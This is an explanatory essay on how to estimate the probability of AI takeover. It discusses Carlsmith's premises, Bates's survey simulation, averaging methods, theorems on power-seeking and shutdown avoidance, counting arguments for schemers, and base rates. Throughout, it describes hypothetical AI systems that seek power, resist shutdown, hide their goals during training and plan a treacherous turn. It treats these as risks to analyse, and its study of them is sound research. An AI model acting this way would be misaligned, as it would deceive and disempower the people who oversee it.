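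Soares wanted a list of things that all have to go right for humanity to survive. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are good at it. To show the method, he made up probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. In his 2022 post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he argued more generally that only one important thing has to go wrong for ruin to follow.

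Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold. For example, alignment could turn out to be easy enough even with less than 20 years to prepare. The 22.5% is therefore a lower bound on survival, just as Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound on catastrophe. If humanity also survives in 20% of the futures in which at least one condition fails, its chance of survival rises to 22.5% + 77.5% × 20% = 38%.

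Someone could accept both calculations, with a 5% chance of catastrophe through Carlsmith's premises and a 22.5% chance of survival through Soares's conditions. In the remaining 72.5%, at least one of Carlsmith's premises and at least one of Soares's conditions fail. Their overall estimate would depend mostly on what they think happens in those futures, so the two lists can't settle the dispute without an argument about that.

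Carlsmith's general reply was that some predictions do need several things to happen together, such as the prediction that you'll win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He agreed, though, that if one underlying cause connects several steps, it should be a premise of its own. For example, "governments are bad at handling AI" might make both high-impact failures and disempowerment more likely. You could estimate the risk if that premise is true and if it is false, then take a weighted average.

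### Ten routes at 5% each

In a disjunctive argument, an outcome is likely because any one of several routes to it is enough. Kaj Sotala made one in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. He argued that an AI could become dangerous by becoming superintelligent, but that one crucial ability might also be enough. It could escape human control, or people could free it because it was useful. Power could end up with one AI or with many.

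These are good replies to a sceptic who has found a problem with a single story. Suppose the sceptic assumes that an AI would have to escape from its developers' computers, and puts the chance of this at 20%. If there is also an independent 60% chance that people would let it operate freely, the chance that it gets free one way or the other is 1 − 80% × 40% = 68%, and the sceptic should have used that figure for this step. But the AI would still have to seek power and overcome resistance, so 68% isn't the probability of a takeover. Most of Sotala's alternatives likewise make one step easier but leave other steps in place.

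Adding up whole routes is riskier. Imagine a list of ten routes to a takeover, each with a 5% chance. The total depends on how they are related:

| How the ten routes are related | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| They always happen together | 5% |
| Each needs the same condition, which has a 10% chance | at most 10% |
| They are independent | 40% |
| No two can happen together | 50% |

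Routes to an AI takeover are likely to share a condition. Hacking, making money, persuading people and developing weapons, for example, all require a capable AI that seeks power. If such an AI has a 10% chance of existing, even a hundred such routes can't raise the chance of a takeover above 10%.

Long lists of routes to catastrophe can mislead people just as long lists of steps can. Someone who gives every route at least a 5% probability, and treats the routes as independent, will get a total of at least 40% from ten routes and at least 64% from twenty. Adding more routes can bring the total close to 100% without any new evidence about AI. Each route needs its own argument and its own probability, estimated on the assumption that the routes already counted haven't happened.

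*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways that AI could contribute to the death of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman present these futures as possibilities people can work to avoid, not as forecasts. Sorting scenarios into categories that don't overlap helps with the overlap problem, because you can add the categories' probabilities. But sorting doesn't supply those probabilities, and the total here would be the probability of mass death involving AI, not of a takeover.

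### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from survival in *AI Survival Stories*. They take a simple argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
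- People ban the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a goal.

Humanity survives unless all four of these barriers fail. Suppose each barrier has the same chance of holding, given that the ones before it have failed. If that chance is 50%, the probability of destruction is about 6%. At 20% it is 41%, and at 10% it is 66%. So an argument that needs four things to go wrong can still give a high probability of destruction if none of the barriers seems likely to hold.

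Carlsmith's 5% is too low if he has overlooked a route to catastrophe, whereas a risk estimate based on Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's four barriers is too high if they have overlooked a way to survive. For example, an AI might try to destroy humanity and fail because people fought back, even though nobody had a reliable way to detect and disable it beforehand.

The list also makes it easier to see what an optimist is relying on. Someone who expects a ban to save us has to explain how countries would agree on one and enforce it. Someone who expects AI systems to have safe goals needs evidence about how those systems get their goals, and can't cite the difficulty of building powerful AI. Someone who is fairly hopeful about all four barriers should ask whether they would fail together. Countries that are racing to build AI are unlikely to ban it, and might also spend less on making it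 safe and detecting problems. If the first two barriers have failed, the last two may be less likely to hold than they would be otherwise.

### Katja Grace's reasons for lower probabilities

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, collected many reasons for doubt in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). They are more useful than a list of extra conditions because several give a reason to lower one of Carlsmith's probabilities.

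Grace argues that companies have an incentive to build systems that are good at their work, but such systems may not pursue a goal consistently enough to be dangerous. A system could plan well for one task without having anything like a goal that guides it across all situations. Carlsmith's 80% already allows for the possibility that companies will mostly use specialised systems instead of APS systems, but a reader persuaded by Grace's point could choose a lower figure.

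Some of her other arguments concern how hard alignment is. An AI's values might differ from ours only slightly, which might not be disastrous. AI image generators learned to produce realistic human faces without anyone specifying every detail, so perhaps AI can also learn human values closely enough. And a system whose goals extend only an hour ahead has little reason to take over the world. These arguments are weaker if developers want AI to run long projects, or if an AI can understand human values without acting on them.

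On disempowerment, Grace also doubts that a smarter AI would overpower us. Humans came to dominate other animals partly by sharing knowledge and building tools over many generations, not through individual intelligence alone. An AI would face people with their own tools, including other AI systems, and it might struggle to get things done if nobody trusted it. Soares would reply that a sufficiently intelligent AI could invent weapons that made it irrelevant whether people trusted it or how many opposed it, so this disagreement depends heavily on how much more intelligent than humans the AI is.

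Her broadest objection is that the usual argument would also prove that corporations should have destroyed us. Corporations can do things no single person can, and they pursue goals that don't match everyone else's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, similarly called China a very misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, and argued that competition and correction generally keep such agents in check. Carlsmith notes that corporations consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them, and neither has to be true of an AI. The comparison gives some reason to expect rivals to restrain an AI, but much less if all the rivals are AI systems too.

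Moderate doubts about several premises can together lower the estimate a lot. If Grace's arguments persuade a reader to lower incentives from 80% to 60%, alignment difficulty from 40% to 25%, and disempowerment from 40% to 20%, leaving Carlsmith's other figures alone, the total falls from 5.1% to 1.2%. But the reader shouldn't count the same doubt twice. If they lowered alignment difficulty because AI systems might have only short-term goals, they have already accounted for many of the futures in which short-term goals would prevent a takeover. They can't lower disempowerment for the same reason, because that probability applies only to futures in which AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage.

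## Simulations that put uncertainty into every step

Carlsmith's reviewers gave very different probabilities for the same premises. Multiplying one best guess per step hides that disagreement. A simulation repeats the multiplication thousands of times with different values, so it gives a range of results.

### How the "Dissolving" essay reached 1.6%

Alex Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, ran a simulation of this kind for the Future Fund's contest. Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe given AGI at about 1.6%, compared with the fund's 15%, and claimed that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in Open Philanthropy's later contest, though the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

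Bates looked for published models that list the steps to an AI catastrophe and put a probability on each, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that used the same premises. Because the contest assumed AGI, Bates dropped the premise about feasibility. To exclude deliberate misuse, Bates included a step in which nobody tells the AGI to do something catastrophic. Bates then surveyed 42 people from online communities that often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert.

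| Step, given AGI and all the steps above | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned AI is at first much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 57.0% |
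| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These averages multiply to 18.7%. When the survey asked directly for the overall risk, the average answer was 23.2%.

Each run of the simulation picked one survey answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied them. A single run might combine one person's answer about incentives with another's about alignment. Across 5,000 runs, about 51% of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The arithmetic mean was about 9.7%.

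The 1.6% is a different kind of average. Bates took the geometric mean of the odds and converted the result back into a probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, for three numbers it is the cube root, and so on.

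### What uncertainty does to a product

In an example with three steps, each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the others.

| Steps at 0.9 | Product | Chance of this case |
|---|---|---|
| three | 0.729 | 1/8 |
| two | 0.081 | 3/8 |
| one | 0.009 | 3/8 |
| none | 0.001 | 1/8 |

The arithmetic mean of the product is 0.125, which is exactly what you'd get by giving each step its average value of 0.5, since 0.5³ = 0.125. This holds for any independent quantities:

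mean of (X × Y × Z) = mean of X × mean of Y × mean of Z

So uncertainty about the steps doesn't by itself lower the expected risk, but it does lower the typical result. Half the time the product is 0.009 or less, and its geometric mean is 0.027. One low value shrinks the product tenfold, and high values can't offset that because a probability can't exceed 1.

The same is true of the survey. Bates multiplied the arithmetic means of the six steps in the comments on the essay and got 9.74%, almost exactly the simulation's arithmetic mean. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, which Bates presents as the effect of accounting for uncertainty, therefore comes from switching averages. The 18.7% multiplies the geometric means of the odds for each step, which answers near 100% pull up. For answers of 50% and 99%, for example, the arithmetic mean is 74.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 91%. Using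 arithmetic means for the steps lowers the total to 9.7%, and using the geometric mean of the odds for the final results lowers it to 1.6%. Bates admitted that changing methods partway was "a tiny bit naughty", but said that other people had implicitly been doing the same.

### When the steps are high or low together

If the three steps are instead either all 0.1 or all 0.9, the product is 0.001 or 0.729. Its arithmetic mean nearly triples, from 0.125 to 0.365, but its geometric mean is still 0.027 and so doesn't reflect the increase in risk.

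Even a forecaster who correctly conditions each step on the earlier ones, as the chain rule requires, can still be wrong about several steps for the same reason. For example, if AI turns out to be better at deceiving people than the forecaster expected, it will be harder both to align and to contain.

One commenter on the essay imagined two people, one who gives each of the six steps a 10% probability and one who gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If you shuffle their answers, as the simulation does, the arithmetic mean falls to 54.5%⁶, or 2.6%. Shuffling creates forecasters who are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, unlike either of the original two.

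Bates replied that the survey answers were only modestly correlated. Another commenter suggested keeping each respondent's six answers together, and Bates found that this gave an arithmetic mean of about 17.3% and a geometric mean of the odds of 2.3%. Some respondents had skipped questions, so the comparison with the simulation isn't exact, but the arithmetic mean rose much more than the geometric one, as it does with the three steps. Bates concluded that assuming independence might be halving the result, which didn't seem fatal given how uncertain everything else was. But 17.3% is above the Future Fund's 15%, so this version of the calculation gives the fund no reason to lower its estimate.

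The essay itself called the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Commenting under Schukraft's announcement, Jaime Sevilla, who has written guides to combining forecasts, called the independence assumption the essay's core problem. Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the ten-step estimate for AGI, came to agree that assuming independence was a bigger error than the choice of average.

Correlation can also lower the risk. For instance, developers might be more reluctant to deploy AI if they find it hard to align. If two steps each have a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, with both values equally likely, the mean product is 0.25 when the steps are independent but 0.09 when one is always high while the other is low.

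Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, raises a similar issue about the four barriers in *AI Survival Stories*. He argues that the relationships between the barriers make destruction more likely than it first appears to someone with no reason to favour one probability over another. To see how this could happen, suppose each barrier's chance of failing could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%. If the four chances are independent, the probability that all the barriers fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If all four barriers have the same unknown chance of failing, that probability is 20%.

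### Which average to use

If the simulation describes your own uncertainty, you should bet using the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. A commenter on the essay gave an example with two coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you can't tell which. You win $80 if both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so overall it is 25%, and you gain $5 on average. If you used the geometric mean of the odds, you would estimate your chance at 9% and turn down a good bet.

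Bates's own results also rule out 1.6% as the overall probability. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, the overall probability is at least 2.5%, even if every other world is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Schukraft's announcement, said the headline figure should have been 9.7%.

Geometric means have better support as a way to combine the opinions of several people. Sevilla said the geometric mean of the odds has performed best in tests on real forecasts of complex events. One reason may be that people with extreme forecasts sometimes know more. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who see the same developing evidence at different times. The experts who look later tend to be better informed and to give more extreme forecasts. The geometric mean of the odds gives extreme forecasts more weight, and it did better than the arithmetic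 mean in this simulation.

The post itself argues for the arithmetic mean. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives every event 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to only 97.5%. Scaling them up to reach 100% would make the first event more probable just because somebody had asked about the other two.

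Two examples from the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* show why neither averaging probabilities nor averaging log odds is always right. In the first, nine people say a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. In the second, the question is whether you'll catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the Covid-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. The forecasts are the same as for the lottery ticket, but here you should listen to the tenth person.

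Even someone who prefers the geometric mean for combining opinions needn't accept the 1.6%. Sevilla said that Bates should have combined the respondents' overall estimates instead of mixing their answers to separate steps. That gives 2.3% if each person's overall estimate is the product of their six answers, but 23.2% if you use the overall estimates people gave directly. Part of this tenfold gap may arise because Bates changed answers of 0% to 1%. Someone who directly put the overall risk at zero was therefore counted as saying 1%, while several low answers to the steps could multiply to far less.

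The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. At a commenter's suggestion, Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step, and the geometric mean of the odds rose to about 7%. Bates still weakly preferred this measure to the arithmetic mean, but said the main point was the spread of the results, which no average can show.

### Do we probably live in a low-risk world?

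Bates explained a low-risk world with an example. An estate agent says that houses in a neighbourhood have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that the risk is 50% for houses wired by an electrician called Smith and 1% for the rest. These figures are consistent if Smith wired about 18% of the houses. A buyer who doesn't know who wired their house can say that the risk is probably 1%. But an insurer covering 1,000 of these houses should expect about 100 fires a year, and would go bankrupt if it based its premiums on the 2% risk given by the geometric mean of the odds.

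We could be more likely than not to live in a world where the risk is below 3%, even if the risk to plan for is 10% or more. But the survey supports this only narrowly, with 51% of simulation runs below 3%. That share was only 35% to 40% when Bates used only the self-described experts, or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers.

It's also unclear whether the runs represent possible worlds. The buyer's risk depends on a fact about the house, whereas the spread in the simulation comes from disagreement between people. Suppose everyone surveyed gave a step 50%. Some might mean that the step is like a coin toss. Others might mean that it's either almost certain or almost impossible, but they don't know which. The simulation would treat the two groups identically, although only the second thinks there is something to find out.

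The choice of steps also matters. With Carlsmith's premises, any very low answer makes the world look safe. Soares's list is of things that must all go right for humanity to survive, so a very low answer there makes catastrophe look likely. If such a list has three steps, each with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, the geometric mean puts survival at 2.7% and catastrophe at 97.3%. A commenter expected a survey built on such a list to give much higher risks, and thought this would be just as misleading. Bates agreed that the structure of the model needed its own study, and narrowed some of the essay's claims to the particular kind of catastrophe it covers.

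The spread is useful to anyone who accepts the simulation as a rough picture of their own uncertainty. If the average risk is 9.7% and 51% of worlds are below 3%, the other worlds average between 17% and 20%. Learning that the risk isn't below 3% should therefore roughly double your estimate. Shuffling the answers probably makes the spread too narrow, because it makes extreme results less likely. With the three steps, the extreme products of 0.001 and 0.729 each have a 1 in 8 chance when the steps are independent, but a 1 in 2 chance when the steps are all high or all low together.

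Bates wanted funders to spend more on finding out which kind of world we live in. The most useful question seemed to be whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them. The experts put the AI's chance of success at 75.9%, compared with 57.0% in the full sample. Using the experts' answer for that step alone raises the product of the steps from 18.7% to 24.9%, more than halfway to the experts' 29.6%.

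## What theory says about power-seeking, and why "most goals" is not a probability

Estimates of P(takeover | AGI) depend heavily on how likely an AI is to seek power that nobody meant it to have. People who think this is likely often argue on theoretical grounds that an AI will probably get more of whatever it wants if it stays switched on, controls money and computers, and can't be stopped. They conclude that most goals would give an AI a reason to seek power, even goals that have nothing to do with power.

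Nick Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence, because agents with different goals converge on the same instruments, or means. He combines it with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might still want to take every computer on Earth and get rid of anyone who could switch it off.

David Thorstad was one of Carlsmith's most sceptical reviewers. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

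- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would seek power.
- Many agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for a takeover depends on the last claim, which is much stronger than the other two.

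### What the theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) express part of this argument mathematically. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states and a reward function sets the reward it gets in each state. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

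Here is a small example. A robot has two choices, and one of them leads to a further choice:

- Switch off, and stay off for ever.
- Stay on, and then choose between:
  - living in the library for ever
  - living in the garden for ever.

The robot cares only about where it ends up. Suppose the three endings are worth 1, 2 and 3 to it, but we don't know which is worth what. There are six possibilities:

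| Off | Library | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | stay on |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | switch off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | switch off |

Staying on is optimal in four of the six cases. It leads to two of the three endings, so the robot's favourite ending is more likely to be one of those two, even though the robot doesn't value survival for its own sake.

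The general theorem compares two moves that lead to separate regions of states, which no other move can reach. Suppose that, once we relabel the states, the larger region offers everything the smaller one does and possibly more. If we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles make it optimal to enter the larger region as make it optimal to enter the smaller one. This is what "most reward functions" means in the theorem. Being switched off usually means entering a region with only one state, so most reward functions in this sense favour avoiding it.

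Turner and colleagues also prove that states with more options give an agent more power, which they define as:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward an agent can get by acting perfectly from state s onwards, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which is subtracted because power is about the future. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor at the front turns the total into a reward per step. In the example, being off has a power of 2, the average value of one ending, while being on, with the choice still to make, has a power of about 2.67, the average value of the better of two endings.

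The count becomes more lopsided with more options. If staying on led to three endings instead of two, it would be optimal in three-quarters of the cases. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a lower bound of three-quarters for their own toy example. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

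These results are a good answer to the claim that a machine couldn't seek power because it has no human instincts. But they are about keeping options open, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad mainly objects that the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument depends on. In Turner's sense, an agent has "power" if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales could seek that kind of power. Avoiding shutdown is still relevant to a takeover, because it would make a hostile AI harder to stop, but it doesn't show that the AI would be hostile.

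He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI. The theorems show that shuffling a good reward function produces many bad ones, whereas we want to know what happens when designers try to choose a good one. Choosing a good one may be difficult, but the theorems don't show that it is.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds an objection to the counting itself. The paper replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland had ten possible endings in the robot example, the robot's favourite ending would be there in ten out of twelve cases, or 83%. By the same reasoning as before, most robots would choose to leave us alone.

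A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then the danger would be easy to fix. They could instead say that a clever AI would see that counting sheep for ever is much like being off, and wouldn't care how many kinds of sheep there were. Thorstad is sympathetic to that answer, but it implies that the number of states on each branch is a poor guide to what an AI would choose, and the original argument relied on that number.

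He makes the same point about himself. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but half of the ways to shuffle his values between those two options favour robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options raises the share that favours a crime to three-quarters, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

Some of Thorstad's other evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that an AI can recognise why a plan is wrong, but not that it would act on those reasons, and an AI that was hiding its goals would give the same answer. Thorstad's objections remove one reason for a high estimate of the risk, but they don't establish an estimate as low as his own.

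### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) accepts for the sake of argument one of the most disputed assumptions behind worries about AI takeover, that a superintelligence's desires would be drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks what such an agent, which he calls Sia, would probably do.

If Sia has to make a single choice between two acts, she has a 50% chance of choosing either one, whatever the acts are. For every set of desires that favours seizing a power station over leaving it alone, there is a mirror-image set that favours leaving it alone. Power might be useful to Sia, but she also has to consider what getting it would require. An agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to take over the world first.

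Gallow does find three biases in other kinds of decisions:

- **Sia prefers acts that leave less to chance.** The effect can be small. In one of his illustrations with three acts, she chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.
- **She tends to keep her present desires.** If she keeps them, she can later pick whichever of two outcomes she now prefers. If she changes them, her new desires will pick for her. If all the possible results are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three, for the same reason that the robot stays on.
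- **She prefers acts that give her more choices later.** If she can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, waiting is the better choice nine times out of ten.

The preference for more choices, which sounds closest to power-seeking, can favour risking death over staying safe. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. She is more likely to play, because more of her possible plans start with playing. Gallow finds no general bias towards gaining resources, improving technology or surviving.

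He also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Even his best-supported bias is open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

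Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that power is a convergent goal. He thinks the idea is more useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That seems plausible, since a little extra power may not be worth the trouble, while control of everything would help with almost any goal. If he is right, the argument is stronger for a superintelligence than for an AI that people could easily resist. But Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument, partly because it may not be hard to train these tendencies out of AI.

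### From a count to a probability

To turn any of these results into a probability, you need to know how likely training is to produce each goal. By the law of total probability:

P(AI seeks power) = the sum, over all possible goals, of P(training produces the goal) × P(AI seeks power | that goal)

Counting goals amounts to treating every goal as equally likely to result from training. In the robot example, that gives a probability of 4/6, or 67%, that the robot stays on. But the actual probability depends on how the robot was trained, even if the table stays the same. If the engineers trained it to switch off when asked, and this worked 95% of the time, the probability of it staying on would be 5%. If they rewarded it only for finishing jobs, and it learned to avoid anything that interrupted its work, the probability might be 99%.

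A trained policy also differs from an optimal one. An optimal policy does as well as possible in every situation, whereas training adjusts a network until it does well on the examples it has seen. The network might not pursue a single goal, and if it does, the goal needn't be the reward its trainers used. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore makes no claim about when power-seeking by large-scale AI could become plausible.

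Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close this gap. They assume that an agent learns some goal during training, and consider all the goals that fit the rewards it received. Many of these goals differ only in situations the agent hasn't met yet, and under most of them the agent does better by avoiding shutdown in a new situation. The argument covers trained agents, but it still assumes that every goal in the set is equally likely.

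Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, rely less on counting goals. They argue that an AI planning what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would earn high rewards by behaving well in training, which would reinforce the goals behind that behaviour. This is a reason to think training might favour dangerous goals, but how strong a reason depends on how often AI systems acquire such goals in the first place.

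### Counting schemers and counting bad networks

Researchers often use the word "schemer" for an AI that plans a treacherous turn. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses a counting argument for expecting schemers. According to this argument, an AI that behaves well for honest reasons needs fairly specific goals, but a schemer could have almost any goal, since good behaviour in training would help with nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training will probably produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith preferred a vaguer version, that there are many ways to end up with a schemer and so the possibility deserves substantial weight, but he admitted that it was "not especially principled".

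Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that AI can't learn anything. Networks sometimes overfit, meaning they memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. There are far more ways to fail on new examples than to get them right, so counting would lead us to expect nearly every network to overfit.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A network could get all 992 right and answer the rest in any way, and almost all of those ways are nonsense. Yet such networks learn to add numbers they haven't seen. In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks were close neighbours of the ones that ordinary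 training finds, but ordinary training produced networks with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give every possibility the same probability if you have no reason to favour any of them. The answer this rule gives depends on how you divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the edge, and a random straight line is drawn across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random. Dreamland has the same problem, because splitting "off" into ten states changes the answer without changing anything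 important.

Some defenders of the counting argument reply that they never meant to count every possible behaviour equally. In the comments on the essay, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger and others defended a corrected version that counts the ways to build a network instead of the things a network could do. Simple behaviours get more weight in this version because there are more ways to build a network that produces them.

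Suppose a program is a string of ten binary digits and every string is equally likely. If a rule takes three digits to write, the other seven can be anything, so 128 of the 1,024 strings produce it. Only one string produces a rule that needs all ten digits. Addition takes far fewer digits to write than a list of millions of arbitrary answers, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks learn to add.

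It doesn't follow that networks learn the goals we want. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, argues that "helpfulness" takes more digits to specify than a goal made of whatever digits happen to be there. If so, simplicity favours the network we want for addition but not for goals. A capable schemer would also give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so good results there wouldn't rule out scheming. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a liar must track both the truth and the story. He counts that as evidence against schemers, though perhaps very weak.

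A video game experiment seems to favour Belrose and Pope. An AI trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this, although countless strange goals would still have fitted the training. But Byrnes can reply that this AI was far too simple to scheme, so the experiment is weak evidence about one that could.

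Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their overfitting example doesn't support a number that low, because showing that an argument for expecting schemers fails is not evidence that schemers are rare. They give other reasons, but only briefly. One is that networks tend to learn behaviour that changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape.

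### What would count as the right distribution

Both sides could in principle accept the same distribution, which is how often the real training process, with its data and network design, would produce each kind of AI if repeated many times. They disagree about how to estimate it. Belrose and Pope would look at the behaviour in the training data and how trained networks behave in new situations. Defenders of the corrected count would weight each possible network by how simple it is, or by how many settings of its internal numbers produce it. Nobody understands large networks well enough to do that count for schemers.

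Even people who find counting useful can end up relying mostly on their beliefs about training. One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* used made-up numbers, giving a superintelligent network picked at random a 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly. The commenter raised this to about 20% for a network that had first learned from human text, and to about 50% after further training to be helpful. The post's author replied that most possible strings of DNA that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would produce it without legs, yet evolution gave legs to many animals.

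Theory shows that an AI could seek power without malice or any instinct to dominate, and that in some decisions more goals favour keeping options open than giving them up. This isn't enough to produce a figure for P(takeover | AGI), but it is a reason for anyone who puts the risk near zero because machines have no lust for power to raise their estimate. Those who put it at 95% only because most possible goals favour power should lower theirs. The size of either change depends on which goals training produces, which is an empirical question.

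## Base rates, and the objection that no number can be justified

People who distrust theories about what an AI would want can look at history instead. No technology has ended humanity, though people have often predicted that one would. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists several predictions of catastrophe, including that nuclear war would kill everyone and that overpopulation would cause mass starvation and social collapse. Civilisation has survived so far, so perhaps the warning about AI will prove wrong too. This argument relies on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar past cases. Forecasters call those cases the reference class.

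### From no disasters to a number

Fifty harmless technologies don't prove that the next one has no chance of ending humanity. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for estimating that chance. If something has happened s times in n cases, the probability that it happens in the next case is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession is like adding two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. If there have been 50 major technologies and none has ended humanity, the probability for the next is 1/52, or about 1.9%. If there have been 1,000, it is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The history is the same in both calculations, but someone who counts electricity as one technology will get a higher risk than someone who counts the telegraph, the light bulb and the electric motor separately.

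Laplace's rule also assumes that, before you looked at the record, every rate of disaster from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. That is a strange assumption about technology, because it implies that after 50 harmless technologies there is still almost a 50% chance that at least one of the next 50 will end humanity. Anyone who finds this absurd should start with more weight on low rates, which gives less than 1.9%.

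Counting species instead of technologies gives a much smaller probability. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone* noted that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests about a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in any ten years. The commenter's own guess for humans was 1 in 10 million. Hubinger's figure of over 10% for the next decade is more than 10,000 times the mammal rate. But no other mammal has tried to build a machine more intelligent than itself, so the mammal rate is weak evidence about the risk to humans, who are trying to build one.

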